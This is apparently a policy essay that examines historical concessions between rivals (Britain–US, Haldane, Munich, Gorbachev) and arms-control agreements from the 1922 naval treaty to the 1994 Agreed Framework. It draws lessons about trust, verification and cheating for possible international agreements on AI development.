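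Scholars disagree about why Britain's concessions to the United States worked. Kupchan (2010), in *How Enemies Become Friends*, argues that London at first wanted only to reduce its commitments in the region, and that friendship came later, helped by talk of Anglo-Saxon unity. In *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 4* (Taliaferro, Anderson and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of Kupchan's book, the political scientist Stacie Goddard argues instead that Britain's decline and threats elsewhere explain the concessions, and that the Anglo-Saxon rhetoric may only have helped to sell them to the public. David Edelstein, as summarised in Takshashila's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, gives weight to both strategy and identity. In his account, Britain was more worried about Germany, saw that American dominance would keep other Europeans out of the hemisphere, and drew comfort from a shared "race feeling".

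In *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Sebastian Rosato argues that Britain and the United States remained unsure of each other's intentions between 1895 and 1906, as did the states in several other supposed cases of mutual trust. If he is right, the case is more useful to a negotiator who does not know a rival's intentions. Britain would have reached a good outcome without ever learning what the Americans wanted in the long run, because it had decided it could do without what they were asking for.

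### The Haldane mission, 1912

Germany had been building a battle fleet since 1898, and Britain had outbuilt it at great expense. In the summer of 1911 the two countries came close to war over Morocco. In February 1912 the British cabinet sent Richard Haldane, the war secretary, to Berlin for private talks. His cover story was that he was studying German education.

The British knew that Germany was about to enlarge its fleet again, but not what the ships were for. Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor, wanted better relations with Britain, while Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the navy, wanted the ships and generally had the Kaiser's support. Haldane could have reported every conversation accurately and still not have known what Germany intended, because its leaders had not agreed. The Germans likewise could not tell whether Britain would join France and Russia in a war, partly because the British cabinet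 had not decided.

Both sides offered something, but each held back what the other most wanted. Bethmann asked Britain to promise to stay neutral if others forced a war on Germany. Tirpitz was willing to delay three extra battleships but not to cancel them. Haldane discussed colonies in Africa and the railway Germany was building towards Baghdad. The Admiralty studied the draft naval law he brought home and found that it would also add thousands of sailors and keep many more ships ready for action all year. Britain then offered only a promise not to make or join an unprovoked attack, which Bethmann considered too little.

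Germany published its naval bill in March and soon passed it. Britain moved battleships from the Mediterranean to the North Sea and came to an understanding with France about which navy would guard which waters. Relations between Britain and Germany improved somewhat in 1913, and they kept negotiating about the railway and Portugal's African colonies, but no agreement on either had taken effect when war began in 1914.

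Historians disagree about whether Haldane had a real chance of reaching an agreement. Fritz Fischer, the German historian who did most to revive the case that Germany was responsible for the war, saw the request for neutrality as an attempt to gain freedom to act on the continent. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), puts more of the blame on British officials, who feared for their ties with France and Russia and saw little need to make concessions for a naval lead they already had.

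The choice of concession may have made the talks hopeless even if both governments were sincere. A promise of neutrality would have done Britain little harm if Germany wanted only protection against France and Russia, but if Germany wanted to dominate Europe, the promise would have let it defeat France first and confront Britain afterwards. Britain would have learned which was true only after war had started, when it was too late to withdraw the promise safely. A limit on battleships would have been easier to reverse, since Germany could have resumed building, but Tirpitz would not grant one, and Bethmann would not press him without the promise of neutrality. Neither government conceded enough to find out how the other would respond, so each could still treat the other's refusal as evidence of bad intentions.

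### Britain and Germany, 1938–39

Britain accepted German naval rearmament in a 1935 agreement. Hitler then sent troops into the Rhineland, annexed Austria and, in 1938, demanded the Sudetenland, the part of Czechoslovakia where about three million German-speakers lived. He said publicly that this was his last territorial demand in Europe. But in November 1937 he had privately told his military chiefs that he meant to take Austria and Czechoslovakia by force, as part of a search for living space.

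British leaders had not heard that speech. From what they had seen so far, Hitler could have been either a nationalist who wanted to unite the German-speaking peoples or a conqueror who was starting with the easiest targets. Chamberlain's first meeting with Hitler led him to favour the more comforting explanation. His military advisers told him that Britain could not stop Germany from overrunning Czechoslovakia. Hitler suspected that Britain and France would not fight, although some of his generals were less sure.

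At Munich on 30 September 1938, Britain, France and Italy agreed that Germany could occupy the Sudetenland, starting the next day. Czechoslovakia took no part in the talks. It lost its border fortifications, which made the rest of the country very hard to defend. Within a month Hitler had ordered his armed forces to prepare to seize what was left, and on 15 March 1939 they marched into Prague. Appeals to German unity could not justify his rule over millions of Czechs. Britain gave Poland a guarantee at the end of March and declared war in September to honour it.

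In *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (2008), Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy argue that British leaders made concessions to Hitler to postpone a war, rather than because they misjudged him, as the traditional view holds. In their account, the leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent war in the end. By the Rhineland crisis of 1936, the leaders believed that the balance of power had already shifted towards Germany, but that British rearmament would reverse this by the end of the decade. Christopher Layne also thinks that Chamberlain was trying to gain time, but in the hope of deterring Germany from fighting at all. In his account, Chamberlain hoped that bombers and better air defences would convince Germany that it could not win quickly.

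Chamberlain's remarks to his cabinet three days after Munich contain evidence for both views. He said it would be madness to stop rearming until other countries did, which fits Ripsman and Levy's view that he was buying time. But he also said he saw no reason to begin a great increase in the programme, which would be odd if he expected war and had just gained time to prepare for it. Angry Bear's *On Appeasement*, a review of a book by Tim Bouverie, reports Bouverie's argument that people invented the buying-time defence afterwards, since Chamberlain considered appeasement a permanent solution and was reluctant to rearm faster even after Munich. The reviewer finds the book's case damning overall but thinks this point needed much more than the few paragraphs it got.

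Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009) continued the argument directly with Ripsman and Levy in *Debating British Decisionmaking toward Nazi Germany in the 1930s*. *When states appease* explains appeasement in a way that depends less on what anyone thought of Hitler. Leaders are most likely to appease when the need for security conflicts sharply with their domestic priorities, and Chamberlain had strong party and electoral reasons to spend money on things other than defence. A leader in that position might believe on some days that concessions would satisfy Hitler and on others that they would buy time, without ever having to choose between the two.

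If British leaders conceded at Munich because they misjudged Hitler, a government considering concessions should look for costly signals and give little weight to promises like his. If they were buying time, a more accurate estimate of his aims would not have changed the policy, and it should be judged by whether Britain grew stronger relative to Germany in the eleven months between Munich and the war.

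The Munich agreement of September 1938 sacrificed Czechoslovakia's defences and gave both Britain and Germany time to prepare for war. The Royal Air Force had only a handful of squadrons with modern fighters that month, but more than forty by July 1940. The dominions, such as Canada and South Africa, had been reluctant to fight for Czechoslovakia but joined the war in 1939, when Hitler's aims were no longer in much doubt. Germany, meanwhile, took over the Czech arms industry and the equipment of an army that had mobilised about a million men, and three of the ten armoured divisions it sent west in 1940 relied on Czech-built tanks. It also reached a pact with the Soviet Union in August 1939. Historians still argue over whether Britain and France would have done better to fight in 1938. The view that Britain was buying time therefore makes the decision look more reasonable than the traditional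 view does, but it does not show that the decision was right.

### Gorbachev's concessions, 1985–90

When Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, the Soviet economy had nearly stopped growing, and the military took a far larger share of national income than in the United States. American officials knew the economy was in trouble but not how badly, and they could not tell whether he wanted to end the rivalry or to recover before resuming it. Gorbachev also had doubts about Ronald Reagan, who was building up American forces and planning a missile shield. In this case, the unclear aims were mainly those of the state making concessions.

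Mikhail Gorbachev's early gestures achieved little. When he stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and asked the United States to do the same, the Reagan administration dismissed this as propaganda and kept testing. His later concessions were harder to dismiss. To reach the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, he stopped insisting on limits to the planned American missile shield and agreed to let inspectors into Soviet bases. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Under it, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men within two years and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, without asking for anything in return. In 1989 he let the communist governments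 of Eastern Europe fall, and in 1990 he accepted a united Germany inside NATO.

Reagan changed his view of the Soviet Union fairly early. In Moscow in May 1988 he said that his description of it as an evil empire belonged to another era. George H. W. Bush's administration was more cautious. It spent its first months reviewing policy, and in April 1989 the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, publicly predicted that Gorbachev would fail and be replaced by someone more hostile. No concession by Gorbachev could have settled this worry about his successor's intentions. As the Soviet Union weakened, the United States did not attack or openly humiliate it, but did push firmly for German membership of NATO. West Germany paid billions of marks towards moving Soviet troops home.

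These concessions may have revealed Soviet intentions or only Soviet weakness. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2000 that economic decline explains most of the retreat. Kydd has used the same events to illustrate how costly signals build trust. Kupchan's work gives a reason to expect that rivals at the time would have seen the concessions as signs of weakness. He finds that the stronger side usually concedes first, and that observers tend to think the weaker side concedes out of necessity, so they learn less about what that side wants.

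Some retreats make more sense than others for a state that is short of money but still wants to expand. Suppose an American official initially sees a 30 percent chance that Soviet aims are limited. He thinks a Soviet Union with limited aims would be 90 percent likely to leave Afghanistan, and an expansionist one that needed to save money would be 60 percent likely to. The withdrawal, which Soviet troops completed in February 1989, should then raise his estimate only to 39 percent. Now suppose he thinks a Soviet Union with limited aims would be 50 percent likely to let Eastern Europe go, and an expansionist one that was merely regrouping would be 5 percent likely to. When it happens, his estimate should rise to about 87 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how weakness can explain why Gorbachev had to give something up even though his choice of what to give up was evidence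 of his aims.

Rosato disagrees even about this case, and counts 1985–90 among the periods when neither side was confident about the other's intentions. His view is compatible with the example, since an estimate of 87 percent would not satisfy a government that feared a disastrous mistake. The acts that would have raised the estimate most also came late, when the Soviet Union had already lost much of its ability to threaten anyone.

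Historians also dispute what Gorbachev got in return. In February 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, suggested to Gorbachev that NATO would not move east if a united Germany joined it. No treaty contains such a promise, and NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999. Some historians think the West misled Gorbachev, while others think the remark concerned only East Germany or was a negotiating position that both sides soon dropped. In either case he faced a commitment problem, because the West would have less reason to consider Moscow's wishes as Moscow grew weaker.

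### Rock, Kupchan and Edelstein

Three political scientists have compared cases like these more systematically. Their samples overlap, and they did not all ask the same question.

Stephen Rock's *Appeasement in International Politics* (2000) examines when appeasement works. It covers British concessions to the United States around 1900 and to Germany in the 1930s, Anglo-American concessions to Stalin during the Second World War, and American concessions to Iraq in 1989–90 and to North Korea up to 1994. According to Pen & Sword, which sells the book, Rock finds very little evidence that dissatisfied states cannot be appeased, or that appeasing one makes a state's later attempts at deterrence less credible. In his account, success depends on the nature of the adversary and of the inducements, and on whether the adversary has other reasons to go along. Kupchan, who draws on Rock's work, reports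 that Rock thinks appeasement suits an adversary that is content with the existing order or aggressive out of insecurity, but not one driven by greed.

Rock writes, in a passage reproduced by the online library Perlego, that concessions are less likely to lead to further demands if the recipient has strong reasons to stay on good terms with the state that made them. Such reasons can limit demands even when nobody knows the recipient's ultimate aims. In 1900, the United States traded heavily with Britain and benefited from a British navy that kept other Europeans away. Hitler, by contrast, wanted little from Britain except that it stay out of his way.

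Kupchan examined twenty cases, from the Iroquois Confederation to the partnership between Argentina and Brazil, to learn how rivals become friends, a more demanding outcome than avoiding war. The successful cases followed a sequence. A state that faces more threats than it can handle makes a concession to one rival, which has to be an unambiguous signal that involves a real sacrifice. If the rival responds in kind, both begin to restrain themselves routinely. Trade and contact between the two societies then grow, and finally leaders and the public start to call the other country a friend. On this account, diplomacy comes before economic ties, and democracy is not necessary, though peace lasts better between states with restrained governments, compatible social orders and similar cultures.

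Kupchan's condition that rivals have similar cultures poses a problem for Washington and Beijing. Taliaferro and colleagues report that he thinks a rapprochement between them would be harder and less complete than the one between Britain and the United States, but not futile. Goddard replies that this gives officials little idea of what to do. She also objects that a theory that includes strategy, domestic politics and identity can fit almost any case. Another reviewer, Seva Gunitsky, points out that the great powers that kept the peace in Europe from 1815 to 1848 had neither compatible social orders nor a common culture, although Kupchan counts them as a success.

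Edelstein told an interviewer in Georgetown College's *Summer Reading* (2018) that many people had expected the United States to try to hold back China's growth, but for some twenty years it had mostly cooperated. This puzzle led him to study earlier power shifts, and *Over the Horizon* describes the same pattern in their early stages. His four cases are Germany after 1871, the United States in the late nineteenth century, Germany between the world wars, and the Soviet Union after 1945. In the 1920s, Britain had to decide whether to constrain Germany "now or later" (Edelstein 2017). It chose later because it was absorbed in its economic troubles, and the two countries cooperated more than anyone expected.

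In Edelstein's account, established powers cooperate with a rising state while its aims remain uncertain and stop when they come to see those aims as hostile. Their view can change because the rising state acts aggressively or because it responds badly to a "litmus test", a proposal that others make to see how it reacts. Takshashila notes, as Edelstein himself admits, that a state that suspects it is being tested will behave well whatever it wants, and a state that does not notice may fail by accident. In the late 1940s American officials interpreted Soviet efforts to gain security as aggression.

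These findings are evidence against the idea that declining states usually attack, but they do not show that delay is wise. Edelstein explains why governments put off a decision, and in two of his four cases the rising state later fought a world war against the powers that had cooperated with it. Albert Wolf, reviewing the book for the Modern War Institute (*David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*), points out that it gives no way to measure how far ahead a leader is looking. Without such a measure, it is easy to conclude after the fact that a government that cooperated must have been thinking about the short term.

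### Which conditions seem to matter?

The table compares the four cases on conditions that recur in these studies. Several of the entries are themselves matters of dispute.

| Condition | Britain and the United States, 1895–1903 | Haldane mission, 1912 | Munich, 1938–39 | Gorbachev, 1985–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the rival have limited aims? | Yes, in practice | Disputed | No | Mostly, but the West wanted Germany in NATO |
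| Could the conceding state reverse the concession? | Hardly, but it lost little strength | Not the neutrality promise, once war had begun | No, and the rival became stronger | Missiles and troops at great expense; Eastern Europe only by force |
| Did other threats press on the conceding state? | Yes, above all Germany | For Germany, France and Russia; for Britain, fewer | Yes, Japan and Italy | Mainly economic decline |
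| Who gained from the time that passed? | Both | Neither conceded enough to gain time | Disputed | The United States |
| What followed? | Lasting good relations | A continued arms race, then war | War within a year | The end of the Cold War and the Soviet collapse |

Whether the rival's aims were limited matches the results best, but a government cannot check this beforehand. It can more easily observe whether it faces other threats. Ripsman and Levy treat appeasing a lesser threat in order to concentrate on a greater one as a separate kind of appeasement, and Britain's policy towards the United States fits this well. In 1938, by contrast, Britain was conceding to its most dangerous rival.

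A concession that a state can withdraw is safer if the rival turns out to be hostile. But Kupchan argues that a concession is a better signal if it is hard to reverse, because the rival then has less reason to fear a trick. Reversibility is therefore a limited guide to which concessions to make. Britain could not realistically have reclaimed its canal rights, yet giving them up did no great harm. The concession at Munich was just as hard to take back, but it also strengthened the rival, which is the danger in Fearon's model of concessions.

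Four cases are weak evidence, and so are three books that share so many of their cases. All three include the Anglo-American rapprochement, so their agreement that concessions can lead to good relations rests partly on the same few years of diplomacy. Rock identifies three factors that affect success, but his five cases cannot cover the eight combinations that would be possible even if each factor were simply present or absent.

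The selection of cases also distorts the record. As Kupchan notes, a state makes a costly concession only when it has some reason to think that the rival is not bent on conquest. If 70 percent of such concessions worked, a government facing a rival that looked much more dangerous could not assume the same odds. Kupchan also leaves out peace that followed conquest or occupation, and his failures are mostly partnerships that began and then broke down, so they would not include an approach that got nowhere, like Haldane's. What people remember creates a bias in the other direction, because successful concessions produce uneventful years, and historians write less about those years than about the lead-up to a war.

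Some outcomes look more settled in hindsight than they are. When Rock published his book in 2000, concessions to North Korea looked like a success because it had agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme, but it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A scholar writing in 1928 might also have called Britain's policy towards Germany a success.

Munich has probably shaped later decisions the most. Jeffrey Record, in a study for the US Army, argues that no historical event has influenced American decisions to use force more since the Second World War. Presidents have repeatedly cited it as proof that force should be used early. Many of them were facing rivals weaker than Nazi Germany, and some of those rivals had more limited aims. American fears of repeating the British mistake probably also hardened policy towards the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, according to Takshashila. The governments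 now facing each other over AI draw their own lessons from history, and Chinese leaders may fear repeating Gorbachev's concessions more than Chamberlain's.

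## What happened when rivals limited weapons they could not fully inspect?

In an arms agreement both sides give something up, so neither has to rely on the other's gratitude. But each has to worry that the other is secretly keeping what it promised to give up. Between 1922 and 1994 governments tried to limit warships, atomic bombs, biological weapons and plutonium, usually without a full view of what the other side was doing. Some of these limits held for years, but the Soviet Union broke one on a huge scale.

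### Warships, 1922 and 1935

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford. In February 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy. The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (UK Foreign Office, 1924) set the eventual size of each fleet of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and the British Empire could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions no country could start building one for ten years. Countries with surplus ships had six months to make them unfit for war and eighteen to scrap them.

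The treaty gave nobody a right to inspect. Each government told the others when it had laid a new ship's keel, and gave the ship's planned length, width and weight. But battleships are hard to hide and slow to build. A government could start a replacement 17 years after the old ship was completed and bring it into service after 20, so the drafters evidently expected construction to take about three years. If both sides built equally fast, a cheat's lead would be about as long as the cheating stayed hidden. A rival that noticed an illegal hull after one year could start its own and finish about a year behind. A one-year lead in one or two ships would probably not have decided a war between fleets that had 10 to 22 capital ships each when the treaty took effect.

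Japan had asked for a tonnage limit of 70 percent of America's, but American codebreakers read the cables in which Tokyo told its delegates that they could settle for 60. Japan also had its own reasons to accept. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, moderates feared what an arms race would do to the economy, and the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the limits would also shrink the American fleet. Japan also obtained a freeze on new bases on most American and British islands in the western Pacific, from which the two countries' fleets might have attacked it.

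The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but not their number, so governments put their effort into building more of them. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped the cruisers of the three largest navies. It also extended the pause in building capital ships to the end of 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

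Some governments cheated on weight, which outsiders could not easily measure. In 1936 an explosion forced the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* into the British dockyard at Gibraltar, where the British found it was well over the weight limit. Japan also built overweight cruisers, but it left the treaty openly, giving notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw two years later. It then secretly built the battleship *Yamato* with guns of about 18 inches, a size the US Navy did not learn until after the war.

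The Anglo-German agreement of June 1935 was simpler. In the *Exchange of notes between the United Kingdom and Germany* (1935), Germany promised to keep its navy at 35 percent of the British Commonwealth's total tonnage. It accepted 45 percent for submarines but kept the right to claim up to 100 percent after talks with Britain. Thirty-five percent of Britain's 1922 allowance for capital ships would be about 184,000 tons, enough for five ships of the largest size. The notes contained no inspection clause. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Joachim von Ribbentrop after the Conclusion of the German-British Naval Treaty*, the British government hoped to prevent a naval race like the one before the First World War.

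Germany told Britain that its battleships *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* would displace 35,000 tons, and built them about a fifth heavier. It stayed within the overall ratio set by the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, but that limit barely constrained it, because its shipyards could hardly have exceeded the ratio before the war anyway. Hitler cancelled the agreement in April 1939, a month after Britain's guarantee to Poland. Germany blamed British "encirclement" and claimed that exchanging information required "open confidence" between the partners (World War II Database, *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement*). Britain replied that the agreement was expressly permanent (World War II Database, *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum*).

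A data centre resembles a warship under construction, because outsiders can see its size but not how good its software is, much as the Americans could not measure the *Yamato*'s guns. But a developer that secretly trains one AI system can then run thousands of copies, whereas a navy has to build each illegal battleship separately. Giving up battleships also saved money because they had no civilian use, but a developer that holds back an AI system loses income.

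### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June its negotiator, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission under which an international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no Security Council member could veto that punishment.

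Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require existing ones to be destroyed within three months, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress. Controls would follow. Moscow also refused to give up its veto.

Whether the United States disarmed first or the controls came first, one side would be exposed. If the United States destroyed its bombs first, the Soviet Union might then refuse inspectors. The Soviet Union had also kept its large armies, while the United States had sent most of its soldiers home. If the controls came first, the Soviet Union would open its mines and factories while the United States kept its bombs. The United States never set a date for giving them up, saying only that it would do so when the safeguards made every participating state secure.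 In July 1946 President Truman wrote to Baruch that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

Both sides could have divided the risk into stages. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war, wanted Washington to define the stages clearly enough to make the plan acceptable, but the American proposal left most of the details for later. Even under a detailed schedule, the United States would eventually have had to give up its last bombs, and by then it would have had to trust the controls completely.

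The planners also disagreed about how much time there would be to respond to a violation. Baruch said another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but only 12 months if it seized one of the authority's plants, or much less if it had prepared in secret. The advisers who drafted the original American plan thought about a year's warning was enough, because other countries could go to war with the offender in that time. Baruch feared the warning might be as short as three months, which may be one reason he insisted on punishment without a veto.

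Cheating would have given a much larger advantage than under the naval treaties because the limit was zero. Ten hidden bombs add little if both sides have thousands, but they could decide a war if nobody else has any.

In December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report based largely on the American proposals, known as the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

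Wu criticizes the Americans for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed, but a better proposal would probably have failed too. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, a month after one of his scientists warned that Moscow seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. But Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, draws the more hopeful lesson that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, although in this case they did not win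 the support of the Soviet government, whose agreement mattered most.

AI shares a problem that the atomic planners faced. In 1946, a committee of scientists found that most of the steps towards peaceful atomic energy were also steps towards a bomb. Baruch's plan would have made the existence of a dangerous national plant a violation, so inspectors would not have had to judge what the plant was for. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* considers a similar solution for AI, which it calls an International Monopoly. But AI is already a large private business, whereas there was hardly any civilian atomic industry in 1946.

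Even complete disarmament would have left dangerous material behind. In 1947 negotiators could not agree on what "destruction" of a bomb meant, and the American delegate argued that the real issue was control of the nuclear fuel inside it. Similarly, a government that deleted an AI system would still have the chips and knowledge to train another, and might also have kept a hidden copy.

### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

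The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that the convention has no formal mechanism for checking whether states comply. The United States had already ended its own programme in 1969, partly because officials thought biological weapons added little for a country with nuclear weapons. If they were right, a state that cheated would gain little, so the lack of inspections would not matter much.

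Soviet leaders evidently thought biological weapons were worth having. In testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, published as *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the programme, said it had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a large testing site. Three ministries and Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, ran parts of it. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat.

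Western governments had suspicions but underestimated the programme. In 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect, Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist at Biopreparat, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

On 15 May 1990 the United States and Britain privately confronted Moscow about its biological weapons programme, and the Soviet government denied everything. According to a 2013 presentation by CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, Kanatjan Alibekov of Biopreparat brought the draft reply to Viktor Karpov, the deputy foreign minister, who told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." Alibekov defected in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin banned the programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The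 History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a book in which Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call the position since then "ambiguous and unsatisfactory", because outsiders do not know what has happened inside three military facilities.

The Soviet Union could not check American compliance either. Leitenberg and Zilinskas think an American disinformation campaign may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the United States had never ended its programme. The Americans had no inspection reports to correct this belief. However, Leitenberg told Congress that the campaign did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the convention.

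In 1991 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a group of experts to look for ways to verify it. After years of negotiation, the United States rejected the draft rules in 2001, partly because inspectors might learn the commercial secrets of its drug companies. AI companies would have the same objection to inspectors who wanted to see their software.

Training the largest AI systems may be easier to detect than a biological weapons laboratory, but a small team using a copied system could be just as hard to find. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds it relatively feasible to verify rules on AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) rates biological weapons as easier to control than AI because outsiders can observe the facilities and partly separate civilian from military work,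 while AI is unobservable software whose uses nobody can separate. This rating seems to underestimate how well large-scale AI development can be monitored. The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that it also overestimates how easily outsiders can identify biological facilities, since dozens went unrecognised for years.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–92

In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union still had thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells and short-range missiles. On 27 September, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched tactical weapons and remove those on its ships. He also took all strategic bombers and 450 long-range missiles off alert, according to *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2011). He invited Moscow to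 respond but did not wait for an answer. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2012) describes crews at 11 bases moving their bombers away from the alert areas the next day. By that evening, no American bomber was on alert for the first time in over thirty years.

Gorbachev replied on 5 October. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* records that he promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles, and to put the weapons from ships into central storage. Yeltsin reaffirmed and expanded these promises in January 1992.

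The promises were not legally binding, and neither side could verify them. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, says the promises led the two sides to withdraw perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons. The American figures are firmer, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (2016) reports that the United States withdrew and destroyed about 2,100 ground-launched weapons. The total American nuclear stockpile fell from 21,392 to 10,979 in four years, partly because of the START treaty on long-range weapons.

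The exchange looks like Osgood's method of small steps, except that the steps were large and both governments already wanted to take them. Sokov and Potter explain in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Moscow's main worry was keeping control of its tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus, and that its reasons closely matched Washington's. With the country collapsing, Moscow had good reason to bring those warheads home even if it suspected the Americans of cheating. Neither side would have gained much by cheating anyway, since both kept thousands of long-range weapons. The United States also implicitly kept the right to put tactical weapons back on its ships in a crisis.

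The lack of verification caused more trouble when relations worsened. In 1996 Russian officials discussed reversing the 1991 commitments in response to NATO's plans to expand. The United States later accused Russia of not keeping all of its promises, but outsiders still could not count the warheads in Russian storage.

AI rivals could most easily copy the initiatives where each side would want the limit for its own safety. For example, both might deny weapons access to AI systems that their own engineers could not reliably control. They would find it harder to agree this way on limits that reduced their income or military strength. Tactical warheads earned no money, and bringing one back from a depot took time and vehicles that satellites might detect, whereas a developer could restore a withdrawn AI system from a stored copy within hours.

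### The Agreed Framework with North Korea, 1994

In 1993 North Korea announced it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, after inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it admitted. The United States reached a deal with it on 21 October 1994. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Agreed Framework Text* (2021), North Korea had a month to freeze its graphite-moderated reactors, which are well suited to making plutonium for bombs, and related plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency would monitor the freeze. In return, a consortium would build two less dangerous reactors, and North Korea would receive heavy oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, according to Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework*.

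The negotiators divided the exchange into stages, which those in 1946 had failed to do. North Korea would dismantle its old reactors only when the new ones were complete. Inspections to account for all of its nuclear material would also come later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*. Washington would therefore go years without knowing how much plutonium North Korea already had, while Pyongyang could not be sure it would ever get the new reactors.

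The plutonium freeze held for eight years, and North Korea never finished the two larger reactors it had been building. But a country can also make a bomb from enriched uranium. The deal referred to an earlier agreement between the two Koreas that banned enrichment, but it did not provide for inspectors to look for enrichment plants. An enrichment plant can fit inside an ordinary-looking building, so it is harder to find than a reactor, which gives off heat that satellites can detect.

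In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea was pursuing uranium enrichment with Pakistani technology. American officials confronted Pyongyang in October, and the consortium soon suspended the oil deliveries. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors. It tested its first bomb in October 2006, and in 2010 it showed an enrichment plant to a visiting American scientist.

Critics think the United States had been paying a government that was cheating. Defenders of the deal think it was a mistake to abandon a working freeze over a uranium programme that was years from producing a bomb. The order of events gives the defenders a strong point. Most analysts think the 2006 bomb used plutonium, and much of North Korea's supply came from fuel that inspectors had been watching until they had to leave. The Americans were right about the cheating, but their response ended the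 plutonium freeze, which was still holding.

An AI agreement could leave a similar gap. CyberScoop, a news site, points out that data and algorithms are almost impossible to control, while only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips. Monitors would therefore tend to watch chips and the largest data centres. A government could respond by improving its algorithms, spreading its training over many small sites or stealing a finished system. Stealing a system would be much faster than enriching uranium, which took North Korea years and required a factory.

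### Trust, interest and the value of cheating

| Agreement | Limits | What rivals could see | Cheating | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Treaty, 1922 | Capital ships in a ratio of 5:5:3 for the three largest navies | Ships and shipyards, but not exact weights | Overweight cruisers | About three years to build a battleship |
| Anglo-German agreement, 1935 | German navy at 35% of the British Commonwealth's | The same | Overweight battleships | The same for battleships, less for submarines |
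| Baruch Plan, 1946 (failed) | No national atomic bombs | Very little inside the Soviet Union | Both sides feared it | From three months to a year if a state seized a plant |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No biological weapons | Very little | A large Soviet programme | None in practice, since its size stayed hidden for 14 years |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–92 | Perhaps 17,000 tactical warheads withdrawn | Bombers leaving alert, but not warheads in storage | Later American complaints about Russia | Short, but both sides kept long-range weapons |
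| Agreed Framework, 1994 | A freeze on plutonium production | Frozen reactors, but not uranium enrichment | A secret uranium programme | Nearly four years from the inspectors' expulsion to the first test |

Trust explains little of how well these limits worked. Two of the more successful cases came in 1922, when American negotiators were reading Japan's secret cables, and in 1991, when nobody in Washington could be sure who would control the Soviet arsenal a year later.

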